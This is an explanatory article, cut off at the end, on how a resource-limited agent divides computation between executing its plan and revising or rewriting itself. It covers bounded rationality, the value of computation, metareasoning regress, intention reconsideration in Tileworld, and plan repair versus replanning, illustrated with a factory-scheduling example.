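# How a goal-directed AI divides its computation between pursuing its goal and changing itself

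## What an agent's computation is divided between

How an agent should divide its computation between pursuing its goal and improving itself is a question in agent foundations, the part of AI theory that studies goal-directed agents in the abstract. An agent is any system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. If an agent has limited processing time, using more of it to run the current plan leaves less for checking that plan or looking for a better one.

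A program might run a small factory on a single processor, with the goal of making as many defect-free parts as it can. Every few seconds it reads the sensors, decides which order goes to which machine, and sends the commands. Its rule is to assign the largest orders first. The same processor can also replay last week's records to see whether this rule causes jams, or simulate other rules. While it does that, commands go out late and machines stand idle.

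An agent's *strategy* is the plan or rule it currently uses to choose its actions. *Execution* is the computation used to carry out that strategy. *Revision* is the computation used to evaluate the strategy or devise another. *The split* is the division of the agent's computation between execution and revision.

Suppose the line makes 100 parts an hour when the processor does only execution, and output falls in proportion to the processing used for anything else. Searching for a better rule with a fifth of the processor then reduces output by 20 parts an hour. If the search takes ten hours and finds a rule that makes 110 parts an hour, the factory loses 200 parts during the search and needs another 20 hours to make them up. If the search had only an even chance of finding that rule, the expected gain would be 5 parts an hour, and making up the loss would take an expected gain over 40 hours.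 The time left in which an improvement can make up for the output lost to finding it is the *remaining horizon*. A factory that closes for good 15 hours after the search ends should not have searched, even if the search succeeded, because the new rule would recover only 150 of the 200 lost parts.

### Three depths of change

The shallowest change the factory program can make is to choose the next step within its plan, which is ordinary execution. For example, if two orders are the same size and the rule does not determine which goes first, the program picks one.

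A deeper change replaces the plan, for instance by swapping "largest order first" for "earliest deadline first". Before an agent can do this, it has to pause the plan and decide whether to keep, repair, replace or abandon it, which is called *reconsideration*. *Bold* agents reconsider their plans rarely and *cautious* agents do so often. For example, a bold factory program might review its rule once a month and a cautious one every hour.

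The deepest change rewrites the method that produces plans. For example, if the program has been finding new rules by making small variations on the old one, it could rewrite that routine to build schedules from scratch. *Self-modification* is a lasting change that an agent makes to its own program, including the part that produces strategies, and the computation it takes counts as revision. The boundary between self-modification and a change of strategy is a little blurred, because a strategy can itself be code, and replacing it then alters the program. Rewriting the planning method differs mainly in that it affects every later plan, for better or worse.

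Human organisations have similar layers. In a model by the computing pioneer Doug Engelbart, "A activity" is an organisation's day-to-day business. The Doug Engelbart Institute, which describes the model, urges organisations to work on their "improvement capability" as well.

Rewrites of the planning method are hard to judge in advance. One proposal gives the agent a *proof searcher*, a subprogram that looks for proofs that a proposed program or rewrite is correct or beneficial. Another is to try the rewrite and measure the results, but the agent's score right after the change can mislead, because a version of the factory program that runs the line slightly worse might be much better at producing good successors. An agent's *metaproductivity* is how good its self-modified descendants turn out to be.

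An agent can make any of these changes without changing its goal. The factory program can discard both its scheduling rule and the routine that found the rule, and still aim to make as many sound parts as possible. An agent that chooses whatever it expects to produce the most of a fixed goal quantity is a *maximiser*. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, a wiki entry on a web forum about rationality and AI, describes a well-known example, an agent that always picks the action it believes will lead to the most paperclips. The entry allows for a bounded version, which only has to prefer the better actions among those whose consequences it has evaluated. This doesn't specify how many actions it evaluates or how long it spends on them, so a maximiser with a limited processor still has to decide how to divide its computation between pursuing its goal and changing itself. According to the entry,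 such an agent would leave its goal alone when modifying itself, because it would expect a version with another goal to make fewer paperclips.

A change of strategy or program can pay off in two ways. Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers, in *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, speak of adaptability when an agent finds better actions for the same situation, guided by past observations. They speak of self-improvement when it finds the same action more quickly, by modifying its own internals. The factory program adapts when it learns to send brittle parts to the slow press. It improves itself, in their sense, when it works out the same schedule in half the time. (Self-modification is a wider term than their self-improvement, because a rewrite can bring better actions, faster ones or both.)

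In the usual formal model of an agent, the agent and its environment take turns, and each waits while the other computes, so speed has no value. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore let both run at the same time. While their agent works through a long calculation, its last output keeps acting on the environment, so reaching the same action sooner is an advantage. If execution and revision share a processor, the time saved can also go to either one.

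### Why the split is a real problem

A second processor used only to search for better rules would not slow the factory's line. But if that processor could have run a second line, the factory would give up that line's output. Sharing one processor does harm only if something is lost while it is busy with other work, which depends on the environment. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) calls an environment synchronous if it stands still while the agent reasons, and real-time if it keeps changing. The *cost of delay* is what the agent loses because the environment changes, or output stops, while it thinks.

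Experiments with language models have put figures on that cost. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, built three video games that advance one step each time the agent has generated a fixed number of tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. If the agent has not chosen a valid move by then, the game applies a default one. They compared two kinds of agent on a scale from 0 to 1:

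- A planning agent reasoned at length and produced plans several moves long. It scored 0.92 when it had 32,000 tokens per step and 0.05 when it had 4,000, because it was carrying out plans for a situation that no longer existed.
- A reactive agent had to choose a move within every step. Its scores held steady under time pressure, but they fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder, because it grabbed the nearest reward and walked into traps.

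The first of these agents uses nearly all its computation for planning, and the second uses nearly all of it to choose the next move. Wen and colleagues then ran a planning model and a reactive model side by side, with one setting that controls how early in each step the reactive model starts. An earlier start gives the reactive model more time to respond to the latest state of the game but less of the planner's reasoning to use. The combination still scored 0.58 under the greatest time pressure and 0.50 in the hardest games. Because it ran two models at once, some of its lead may come from extra computation rather than a better division of it.

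Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, tested the effect of time pressure more directly by running the same games both live and paused for each decision. GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model that takes about 19 seconds per response, beat the much faster Jev in five of six game types when the games were paused. In live play, it averaged 1.51 out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. Because the two models differ in more than speed, comparing each model with itself gives cleaner evidence. GPT-6.1-sol did worse live than paused in all six games, and Jev did worse in five. Speed alone was not enough to score well, as the fastest model tested, at a quarter of a second per response, averaged only 7.42.

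Pan and colleagues then moved revision to the time between live games. GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures, tested corrections in paused games and wrote instructions for Jev to follow in the next live game. Two rounds of this raised Jev's average from 13.51 to 24.19. The method mostly avoids the problem of dividing computation, because the clock stops during revision and a different model does the work. A factory that runs day and night on one processor has no pause in which to make revisions.

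The same experiment illustrates another difficulty, that nobody knows what a search will find before running it. Pan and colleagues adopted new instructions only if they scored better than the old ones on a separate set of games. In the second round, the new instructions did worse in two of the six game types, Mario and an obstacle game called Temple, so the old ones stayed in place. The work on those two produced no improvement, and no one could have known that beforehand. An agent can therefore judge a computation only by its expected result. The *value of computation* is how much a computation is expected to improve the agent's choice, minus the value of the time and resources the computation uses.

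An agent that could finish any calculation in no time would not have to divide its computation between pursuing its goal and changing itself. It would compare every available strategy at every instant and carry out the best one, without taking any time from its work. This is close to the classical ideal that Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call perfect rationality, which means acting at every instant to maximise expected utility, given what one has observed. They point out that choosing an action takes computation and computation takes time, so no such agent exists outside trivial environments. Their example is a chess program that always finds the right move but takes 10<sup>50</sup> times too long.

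### Bounded rationality and the cost of thinking

The study of agents with limited capacity for thinking began in the 1950s. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon proposed replacing the all-calculating "economic man" with a kind of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have. He treated limits on computation as constraints on choice, just as an animal's top speed limits where it can go. He later called this approach *bounded rationality*. His best-known rule, satisficing, is to examine options until one meets a preset standard. The statistician I. J. Good had remarked in 1952 that applying the rules of rational behaviour takes time and effort, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts. By 1971 he was distinguishing the classical ideal, "type I" rationality, from *type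 II* rationality, which he defined, as quoted by Russell and Subramanian, as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". In 1967 another statistician, Leonard Savage, gave the example of someone who has to bet on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the classical theory, that person would have to compute the digit, even if doing so cost more than the prize.

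Under Type II rationality, an agent must find the best trade-off between thinking and acting, which itself takes thinking. *Metareasoning* is reasoning about which computations to run and when to stop; Cox and Raja, in *Metareasoning*, describe it as the monitoring and control of reasoning. Russell and Subramanian object that the metareasoning problem is often harder than the problem it is meant to help solve. If the factory program tried to find the ideal split before each decision, it might use more computation for that than for either pursuing its goal or changing itself.

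Russell and Subramanian look for the best program overall rather than the best deliberation in each case. They call an agent *bounded optimal* if no other program that could run on its machine would do better in its environment. In the factory example, this means comparing whole programs, each with its own way of checking and searching, by how many parts they make over the whole time they run. A program with a crude rule such as "give one hour in twenty to revision" can be the best one if working out a more precise rule would take more time than it saves. This standard avoids the regress because some program can meet it, though somebody still has to find that program. Russell and Subramanian show how to find it for a simple class of machines, using an automated mail sorter as their example.

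### Exploring is a different choice

The split differs from the more familiar choice between exploring and exploiting, though the two are easy to confuse. The standard model of that choice is the bandit problem, named after a slot machine with several arms whose payouts are unknown. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, describes it as a choice between the arm that has paid well so far and arms that might pay more. Both options are actions in the world, and choosing one may take no more computation than choosing the other. The factory is exploring if it runs every tenth batch with an untried coolant, which spoils some parts. Simulating the coolant instead would use processor time without spoiling any.

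Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) show in *Selecting Computations* that the difference between real trials and simulations matters in practice. Every trial in a bandit problem is a real action, so a bad choice loses reward, whereas a simulation usually takes the same amount of computation however bad the simulated action would be. Yet UCT, a widely used method for deciding which lines of play a Go program should simulate, takes its rule from bandit theory. Hay and colleagues argue that this steers the program away from moves that currently look poor, even though simulating a poor move does not harm its position in the actual game. Bandit rules also have no criterion for when to stop simulating and move. The rules they derived for simulations did better than the bandit rule on a range of one-shot choices and in Go.

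The two problems often occur together, since trial batches produce data and evaluating that data counts as revision. But each can occur without the other. An agent with unlimited computation would still need to explore, because it cannot work out facts for which it has no evidence. A chess program has the rules and the full board position, so it doesn't need to experiment, but it must still decide when to stop computing and move.

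## When one more computation is worth its cost

Russell and Wefald (1991), in *Principles of Metareasoning*, gave the value of computation its standard form. An agent usually has some best guess about what to do before it starts a computation, and the result may change that guess. The value of the computation is the expected utility of the action the agent will choose afterwards, minus the expected utility of the action it would choose now, minus the cost of delay:

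V(c) = E[U(a<sub>c</sub>)] − E[U(a<sub>0</sub>)] − C(c)

Here c is the computation, a<sub>0</sub> is the action the agent would choose now, a<sub>c</sub> is the action it will choose after c, U is utility and C(c) is the loss caused by delay.

Suppose the factory's current strategy is worth 10 over the remaining horizon, and an alternative is worth either 16 or 0, at even odds. The alternative's average is 8, so without a test the factory keeps its current strategy. If a test revealed the alternative's true value, the factory would switch and get 16 half the time, and otherwise stay and get 10, for an average of 13. The test therefore adds 3 on average, and is worth running only if running it takes away less than 3.

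All of this gain comes from the cases where the agent switches to the alternative. If the alternative could never be worth more than 9, the test would be worth nothing, however much the agent learned from it. An unreliable test is also worth less. If it is right 80% of the time, a favourable result raises the alternative's expected value to 12.8, and the gain falls from 3 to 1.4. If it is right 62.5% of the time, a favourable result raises the expected value only to 10, and the agent gains nothing by running the test.

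A test that stops work leaves the better strategy less time to run. Suppose the factory earns its 10 evenly over ten hours and has to stop the line during the test. With a gain of 3 over the full ten hours, the factory can expect 13 × (1 − t/10) after a test of t hours. This is more than 10 only if t is below about 2.3 hours, not the three hours we would get by dividing the gain by the current earnings of 1 per hour. With five hours left instead of ten, the limit halves.

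How much an agent loses by thinking longer also depends on what it does while it thinks. A robot that plans while moving loses nothing by thinking until it needs the next part of the plan. Cserna, Ruml and Frank (2017) point out in *Planning Time to Think* that a slower action can then be better because it leaves more time to plan what comes next, even though planning programs usually prefer the faster of two routes to the same place.

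### Valuing one computation at a time

A computation can also be valuable because of the computations it leads to. *Learning to select computations* (2017) therefore defines the value of a computation as the improvement from running it and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of the whole sequence. To calculate this exactly, an agent would have to consider every later computation and every result it might produce. Russell and Wefald simplify this by valuing each computation as if it were the last one before acting.

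The shortcut can fail badly. Suppose the current strategy is still worth 10, but the alternative is now the sum of two parts, each equally likely to be worth 8 or −4. Each part averages 2, so the alternative averages 4. If the agent tests one part and the result is good, the alternative's expected value rises to 8 + 2 = 10, which only equals the current strategy. If the result is bad, it falls to −2. Neither result gives the agent a reason to switch, so either test alone is worth 0. But if the agent runs both tests, it has a one-in-four chance of finding that both parts are good and the alternative is worth 16, which is 6 more than the current strategy. The two tests together are therefore worth 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 before costs.

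An agent that values one computation at a time would never run the first test if it used any resources. After one good result, though, the remaining test would be worth 3, because the alternative would then be worth either 16 or 4. Valuing computations one at a time gives the right answer when each computation adds less than the one before and uses at least as many resources. Here the second test adds more than the first. The same can happen with a new strategy that works only if several uncertain things all turn out well.

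In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald acknowledged that the assumption is "untenable in general" but used it in a program for the board game Othello. The program always chose the search step with the highest estimated value of computation. It soundly beat a program that used alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move, and it examined significantly fewer positions. Both programs used the same formula to judge a position.

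### Choosing computations as a decision process

Hay and colleagues avoided the shortcut by treating the choice of computations as a decision process of its own. They used a Markov decision process, the standard model for a sequence of decisions with uncertain results. In their version:

- The state is the list of results the agent has computed so far.
- In each state, the agent can run another computation or stop.
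- Each computation costs a fixed amount, c.
- When the agent stops, it takes the option that looks best and receives that option's expected utility.

A policy is a rule for what to do in every state. Its value is the expected utility of the option the agent finally takes, minus c times the expected number of computations. In the two-part example, the optimal policy for a small c is to test one part, then test the other only if the first result is good. This policy takes 1.5 tests on average and gains 1.5 − 1.5c, so it is worth following if c is less than 1.

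Hay and colleagues proved a limit on how much an optimal policy computes. The *value of perfect information* is how much better the agent would do, on average, if it knew the true utility of every option before choosing. If N is the number of computations, then under the optimal policy:

E[N] ≤ (value of perfect information) / c

No amount of computation can gain the agent more than complete knowledge would. If the agent expected to lose more than that by computing, it would do better to stop at once, and this limits how many computations it should expect to run. In the two-part example, perfect information is worth 1.5. If each test lowers the agent's payoff by 0.5, the limit is 3 computations, and the optimal policy runs 1.5 on average.

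The limit applies only to the average. Hay and colleagues give an example in which one option succeeds half the time and another succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time, with both rates equally likely. The agent can simulate the second option as often as it likes. One simulated success and one simulated failure cancel out, returning the agent to even odds between the two rates. If it was right to start simulating, it is right to continue, because the computation already used doesn't affect the choice it now faces. Longer runs of this kind are exponentially less likely, but the optimal policy has no maximum number of simulations. An agent can therefore use more computation on a decision than the decision was worth and still have followed the best policy.

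Other problems do have a fixed maximum number of simulations. If one option has a known value and the other's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the optimal policy never runs more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, where c is the cost of each one. If c is 0.001, the limit is 247. The limit exists because each new result moves the estimate less than the one before, until no further result could be worth its cost.

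Hay and colleagues also worked out when the one-step shortcut goes wrong. An agent following the shortcut never continues computing when the optimal policy would stop, but it may stop too early. Stopping is optimal if the agent would stop under the shortcut both now and in every state it could reach by computing further. The two-part example fails this condition because the agent would run the second test after a good result on the first.

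They proposed a *blinkered* policy as a compromise. It considers any number of further computations, but only about one option at a time, and it requires each computation to concern only one option. It solves the two-part example because both tests concern the same option. In an experiment with 25 options of unknown success rates, the blinkered policy did significantly better than every other policy they tried. The one-step policy soon stopped improving as simulations used fewer resources, because it quickly reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice.

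They also show that an agent can't always rank computations by looking at each option separately. In one of their examples, option A is worth 1.5 or −1.5, option B is worth 1.75 or 0.25, and a third option has a known value. Each uncertain option has even odds, and examining one to learn its true value subtracts 0.2 from the agent's final value. If the known option is worth 0, it is better to examine A first, because B already looks best and A might turn out to be better. If the known option is worth 1, it is better to examine B first. So when an agent is considering several new strategies, the best one to investigate can depend on how well its current strategy is doing.

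When Hay and colleagues applied their approach to Go on a small board, they let the program save unused simulations for later moves, so using a simulation meant giving up whatever it might have been worth later in the game. At 10,000 simulations per move, their program won 64% of its games against a version that used the bandit-based rule. The advantage was greatest with a moderate number of simulations per move. With very few, stopping early led to poor moves, and with very many, the saved simulations added little.

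These results assume that the agent knows the probabilities and that every computation has the same cost. Hay developed the theory further in *Principles of Metalevel Control*. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) extends metareasoning to agents that must also learn how their environment works, and uses bandit problems to predict how people with limited capacity for thinking will explore.

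### Choosing computations also takes computation

Finding the optimal policy can take more computation than the policy saves. With one known and one unknown option, the time to find it grows with 1/c<sup>2</sup>. If c is 0.001, the agent needs something like a million steps to plan the use of at most 247 simulations. Hay and colleagues recommend finding the optimal policy when c is large or the decision is critical. When c is smaller, the agent would first have to decide whether finding the policy was worthwhile. That decision takes computation too, and so does deciding how long to spend on it.

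In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) asked whether this regress makes the idea of optimal thinking inconsistent. In one of his examples, an agent can take $100 or choose an action that pays $200 unless a certain 500-digit number is prime, in which case it pays nothing. The agent knows this rule but doesn't know whether the number is prime. It could guess or test the number, but each way of reducing its uncertainty introduces more. It may not know how long the test will take or which algorithm is fastest. It could consult a book of algorithms, but it may not know whether that is worth the time.

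Lipman treated this as a question about how a theorist should model the agent. Level 0 contains the agent's basic actions, level 1 contains its procedures for choosing an action, level 2 contains its procedures for choosing among those procedures, and so on. He looked for a set of options that already includes every way of reducing the agent's uncertainty about those same options. Such a set is a *fixed point*, because adding another level leaves it unchanged.

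Combining all the finite levels doesn't generally give a fixed point. For example, a procedure that runs a computation about level 1, then one about level 2, and so on without end belongs to no finite level. Lipman proved that combining all the finite levels, building more levels on top and continuing in this way always reaches a fixed point, provided there is a limit, possibly very large, on how many aspects of the agent's uncertainty a single computation can address. The finite levels are enough if the agent has a finite set of symbols and a limited number of steps, and each computation addresses finitely many aspects, as is the case for a real computer with a deadline.

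At the fixed point, the agent chooses whatever looks best to it, and there is no further level at which to ask how it chose. So it is consistent to assume that an agent with limited capacity makes what it sees as the best use of that capacity. But this gives the agent no method to follow, because the proof shows that a fixed point exists without showing how to construct one, and the theorist, not the agent, works through the levels. The agent's view of its options may also be badly mistaken. Lipman adds that no procedure can resolve the agent's uncertainty about that procedure, so some uncertainty always remains.

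### Deciding whether to think or act

*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, 2015) studies a problem closer to the split between pursuing a goal and changing oneself. At every step, the agent either takes the action its current plan recommends or pauses to improve the plan. Either choice carries a penalty, and the world may change while the agent thinks. One example is a Mars rover that needs to plan as a sandstorm approaches.

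They modelled thinking as running a solver, a program that works out a plan one instruction at a time. The agent decides what to do based on the state of the world and how far the solver has got. They proved that finding the best way to alternate between thinking and acting is at most *polynomially* harder than running the solver to the end. This means the extra time grows no faster than some fixed power of the solver's running time, such as its square.

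Lin and colleagues concluded that the optimal method is impractical. It takes noticeably longer than solving the original problem, so the agent has to decide how much time to give the method, and the regress begins again. Setting up the calculation may require running the solver to the end, which uses all the computation the agent was trying to ration. The agent would also need to know in advance how the solver will progress.

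They therefore built an approximate method that uses the one-step shortcut. Their solver keeps an upper limit on the expected cost of each action, and these limits fall as it works. They assume that each limit's next fall will be between zero and the size of its last one. If falls of that size could change which action looks best, another round of thinking may be worthwhile. Otherwise, the estimated value of another round is zero. The agent repeats the estimate at every step, so it can still think for several rounds in a row.

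Lin and colleagues tested the method on a 100-by-100 grid, where the agent had to reach a goal in changing winds. They compared it with agents that planned for a fixed number of rounds at the start and agents that planned with a fixed probability at each step. The costs given below for the best plan exclude the cost of finding it.

| Test | Cost of the initial plan | Cost of the best plan | How the approximate method did |
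|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stays put while thinking; price of thinking varies | 1,089 | 103.9 | Beat the best-tuned simple rule at every price |
| Agent stays put while thinking; price of acting varies | 767.3 | 68.1 | Beat the best-tuned simple rule at every price |
| Thinking and acting are very expensive at the start | 979 | 113.5 | Did well, by moving away first and thinking later |
| Wind carries the agent while it thinks, mostly away from the goal | 251.4 | 66 | Gained little and sometimes got stuck |
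| The same, with an extra wind that helps it recover | 119.4 | 66 | Did much better than without the extra wind |

The method failed in the fourth test because of how it estimates the value of thinking. To make that estimate, it must have seen the limits fall at least once in the agent's current position. When the wind blew the agent somewhere new, the agent had to think again to get that information, and while it thought, the wind blew it somewhere else. Planning for one to three rounds at the start and never again was close to the best possible policy.

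Lin and colleagues also tried looking several rounds of thinking ahead, but got poor results because each prediction relied on earlier ones and the errors built up. Looking further ahead did help in tests by Hay and colleagues, whose agents knew the exact probabilities. When an agent has only rough estimates, looking just one step ahead can be the better choice, even though it overlooks some gains. These tests also penalized the agent for thinking and moving but not for estimating whether to think, so they don't show how much of the benefit would remain if that were penalized too.

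### Stopping the regress in practice

The usual practical answer is to use a fast, fixed rule at the top level instead of having the agent reason about which computation to run. Lin and colleagues' estimate is a rule of this kind, since its running time grows only in proportion to the number of available actions. *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources* likewise proposes quick calculations, made as the agent runs, to control reasoning that takes much more computation. A fast rule will sometimes choose the wrong computation, but it is still worth using if those mistakes set the agent back less than the extra work of choosing more carefully would.

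A designer can also do some of the metareasoning before the agent starts. Russell and Subramanian mention a method of Russell and Wefald's that works out parts of it in advance, so that the running program can quickly estimate how a computation would affect what it intends to do. A designer who knows how fast planning improves results can decide in advance how long the agent should plan before it acts.

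Alternatively, the agent can learn the rule from practice. *Learning to select computations* uses the fact that the true benefit of a computation lies between the one-step estimate and the value of perfect information. For the first test in the two-part example, these bounds are 0 and 1.5. The method learns from practice problems how much weight to give such estimates. It came close to the optimal policy on problems of when to stop computing, how to divide computation between competing options, and how to plan. It was also useful in a simulated emergency, even after counting the time the rule itself took to run. The learning takes computation too, so it is worthwhile only if the agent will face enough similar decisions afterwards.

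Someone still has to choose the fixed rule or the learning method, which leads to the more general objection that no agent can fully justify its outermost policy. Suppose the factory program pauses scheduling to look for a faster scheduling algorithm, and finds one. It then writes a procedure to decide when such searches are worthwhile, and later another to improve that procedure. At some point it has to stop, or the line will never run. When it stops, it has never compared its outermost procedure with an alternative, and any explanation of why it spent the last second as it did will eventually rely on that untested procedure.

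When an agent decides whether to search for a faster algorithm, it doesn't know what it will find, so it needs some way to estimate its chances of saving more time than the search takes. If it finds one, it can count the time saved to check whether the search was justified in hindsight.

Another reply is that the levels need not be separate. A single decision procedure could apply to its own workings, and anything it learned about making decisions would then help at every level. But a procedure capable enough to do this would contain many smaller parts that make choices, and it can't run in full for each of those choices because it is built out of them.

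People who build learning systems often use one program to tune the settings of another, but they rarely build a third to tune the tuner, because each extra level takes many times more computation and usually improves the result less. These diminishing returns are a sensible reason to stop adding levels, but the evidence comes from past systems and doesn't prove that the next level would be a waste.

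In the most technical reply, the designer keeps the outermost algorithm fixed instead of having the agent justify itself, and proves a limit on how much worse the algorithm can do than the best available policy across a wide range of possible environments. Within that limit, the agent can learn to use its computer well. As in bounded optimality, the designer judges the whole program from outside. The guarantee depends on the range of environments the designer assumed, and the agent may have no way to check that its own environment is among them.

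## When to stop following a plan and reconsider it

An agent that weighed every computation before every action would get little else done. Most agents avoid this by making a plan and following it for a while. In the 1980s the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that people need plans partly because their time and attention are limited. A plan settles some questions in advance, so people don't have to think about them again. Someone who has decided to catch the 8:15 train doesn't compare it with the bus at breakfast, and she can arrange a meeting for ten, assuming she will be on it. If she reconsidered every few minutes, she would do as much thinking as someone with no plan, and nobody could count on her for the meeting.

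A committed agent thinks less about whether to change its plan, so it will sometimes carry on with a plan that it would drop if it thought again. But it can't keep every plan to the end. For example, a traveller whose train is cancelled needs another way to get to her meeting.

Computer scientists built this idea into belief-desire-intention agents, programs that keep separate records of what they take to be true, what they would like to achieve and what they have committed themselves to. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, traces the design to Bratman's work. Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, describe how such an agent runs:

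1. It observes the world and updates its beliefs.
2. It decides whether to reconsider its intentions.
3. If it reconsiders, it lists its options, chooses among them, and makes a new plan if the old one no longer fits.
4. It carries out the next action in the plan and goes back to the first step.

The second step determines how the agent divides its computation between execution and revision. It runs before every action, so it is useful only if it takes much less computation than the third step. The agent can err by reconsidering and keeping the same intentions, which wastes computation, or by carrying on when reconsidering would have changed them.

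### How often to reconsider

The factory program can balance these two errors with a short calculation. Suppose each review of its scheduling rule stops the line for six minutes, which loses 10 parts. About once every 50 hours, conditions on the factory floor change and the rule stops suiting them. The line then loses 20 parts an hour until the next review corrects the rule. If the program reviews the rule every T hours, a change comes on average halfway between two reviews, so the total loss in parts per hour is about:

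10/T + (20 × T/2)/50 = 10/T + 0.2T

A program that reviews its rule every hour loses 10.2 parts an hour, nearly all of them to reviews that change nothing. The best interval is √50 hours, or about seven, at which the program loses 2.8 parts an hour. The formula holds only when the interval T is well below 50 hours, so it doesn't apply to a program that reviews its rule once a month. That program would lose more than 18 parts an hour because it would spend most of the month running a bad rule.

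The best interval between reviews depends on how often conditions change and how many parts each review loses. It would halve if conditions changed four times as often, and double if each review lost four times as many parts.

Experimenters studied the same trade-off in Tileworld, a simulated grid on which a robot scores points by filling holes that appear and disappear unpredictably. In *Introducing The Tileworld*, Pollack and Ringuette (1990) designed it so that an experimenter could adjust both the world and how the robot reasons. They hypothesized that the best way to control an agent's reasoning depends largely on its environment.

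Kinny and Georgeff's *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991) compared bold agents, which finished each plan before making another, with cautious agents, which reconsidered at every opportunity. It tested both in a simplified Tileworld, varying how fast the world changed and how long planning took.

Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents kept stopping to reconsider and reaching the same conclusion. Cautious agents did better when it changed quickly, because a bold agent would keep heading for a hole that had already disappeared, or pass by a new one that was closer. Longer planning times favoured bold agents, since each reconsideration took more time away from moving.

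Tileworld makes it fairly easy to change plans. An agent that gives up on a hole loses only the steps it has taken towards it, whereas a factory that switches schedules may be left with half-finished parts. Losses like the factory's are a further reason for boldness, and the experiments mostly leave them out.

### Letting the agent decide when to reconsider

A designer who knows how fast the world will change can choose a bold or cautious policy in advance. Schut and Wooldridge wanted the agent to make this choice itself as conditions changed. They used Russell and Wefald's value of computation, treating the next step of the current plan as the default action and the whole process of reconsidering as a single computation. The agent reconsiders if the value of doing so is positive.

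In Schut and Wooldridge's Tileworld experiments, this agent did better than agents with fixed policies. But it needed the probabilities with which its world changed, and those probabilities had to stay the same. They acknowledge that this is a demanding assumption. Some of the agent's advantage may also have come from having these probabilities, which a simple bold or cautious agent doesn't use.

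Cariani objects that existing rules for reconsideration either are too specific to one task or need too much computation. He proposes that an agent should reconsider when an alternative that conflicts with its plan looks valuable enough on some measure it can check with almost no computation. For example, the factory program reads the price of every incoming order anyway, so it could review its schedule whenever an order pays three times the usual rate. However, it would miss opportunities it could find only by calculation, such as two ordinary orders that could share one machine setup.

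### Whether to repair the plan, replace it or give up

An agent that finds its plan broken can repair it, make a new one, or give up on what the plan was meant to achieve. Repair may not save computation, even though most of the plan already exists. Nebel and Koehler proved that reusing a plan can take as much computation as planning from scratch, and that changing as little as possible can take more, because the planner has to find a plan that works and also work out how much of the old one can stay. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026), an unreviewed theoretical preprint, cites this result.

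A better reason to repair a plan rather than replace it is that other people may be relying on it. Fox, Gerevini, Long and Serina (2006) used the term *plan stability* for how little a plan changes when an agent revises it. They measured the change by counting the actions that appear in only one of the two plans. If the old plan has actions A, B, C and D, and the new one has A, B and E, the difference is three. In one set of their tests, repair changed 8.9% of the actions in the first step of the original plan and replanning changed 66.0%, according to Tewari. Repair's advantage grew with the size of the problem.

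A new plan can stay close to the old one and still break a promise, though. Suppose the factory has told a customer that an order will be ready on Friday. A schedule that delays only that order breaks the promise, even though it changes less than one that keeps the order on Friday and rearranges everything else. Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014), in *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning*, compared three aims on simulated warehouse problems: planning afresh, staying close to the old plan, and keeping commitments to others. They found that a planner pursuing one aim was a poor substitute for one pursuing another. Designers therefore need to decide why they want stability before they choose how to measure it.

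Yuan and colleagues (2026) used a travel-planning benchmark to compare replanning from scratch, hierarchical repair and local editing after disruptions to a trip. No strategy was best in every case. In Tewari's account of the results, repair methods kept 86–92% of the itinerary, while full replanning kept 57–65%. Hierarchical repair matched or beat full replanning on success rate except when several disruptions happened together and the strongest model did the replanning. With that model and a single disruption, the two had the same success rate, but repair changed the itinerary about a sixth as much. So the choice depends on how extensive the disruption is, how capable the planner is, and how much it matters to keep the rest of the trip.

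Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, proposes a model that combines these considerations. The agent compares three payoffs:

- Repairing gives the value of a good new plan, minus the shortfall in the repaired plan's quality, the cost of making the repair, and a charge for each action changed.
- Replanning gives the full value of a good new plan, minus the cost of planning and the same charge for each action changed.
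- Abandoning gives whatever the agent could get by doing something else.

Suppose a machine breaks down during a batch, and the best new schedule would produce 1,000 parts, minus 60 lost while the program computes it. Repairing the old schedule would lose 10 parts for each affected order, because the repair also takes computation and the resulting schedule is worse. The program should repair the schedule if the breakdown affects fewer than six orders and replan if it affects more than six.

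Now suppose moving an order also loses 5 parts because workers and suppliers have to adjust. If replanning would move 20 orders, it would lose 160 parts in total, while repair would lose 15 for each affected order. Repair is now better for up to ten affected orders. If the program could instead make 900 parts of another product on the line, it should never replan this batch, since replanning would yield only 840. It should repair the schedule if the damage affects six orders or fewer and otherwise abandon the batch and switch products.

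A plan's structure affects how many steps a single failure disrupts. If ten steps each depend on the one before, a failure at a random step affects 5.5 steps on average, counting the failed step and all the later ones. If the same ten steps form two independent chains of five, the average is three. A plan with many long chains of dependent steps is therefore more likely to need replacing.

Tewari also shows that an agent may be right to continue a plan it would never choose if it were starting now, because revising the plan takes effort. But if replanning took no effort and nobody relied on the old plan, the best policy in his model would be to replan after every disturbance. He checked his results on thousands of randomly generated cases, which tests the mathematics, but he did not fit the model to data from real agents.

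### Language-model agents that plan too often

Replanning that takes no time from acting can be expected to do no harm only if the new plans are good enough. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) tested how often language-model agents should plan in games that wait for each move. The agents lost no game time by planning, so any harm had to come from something else.

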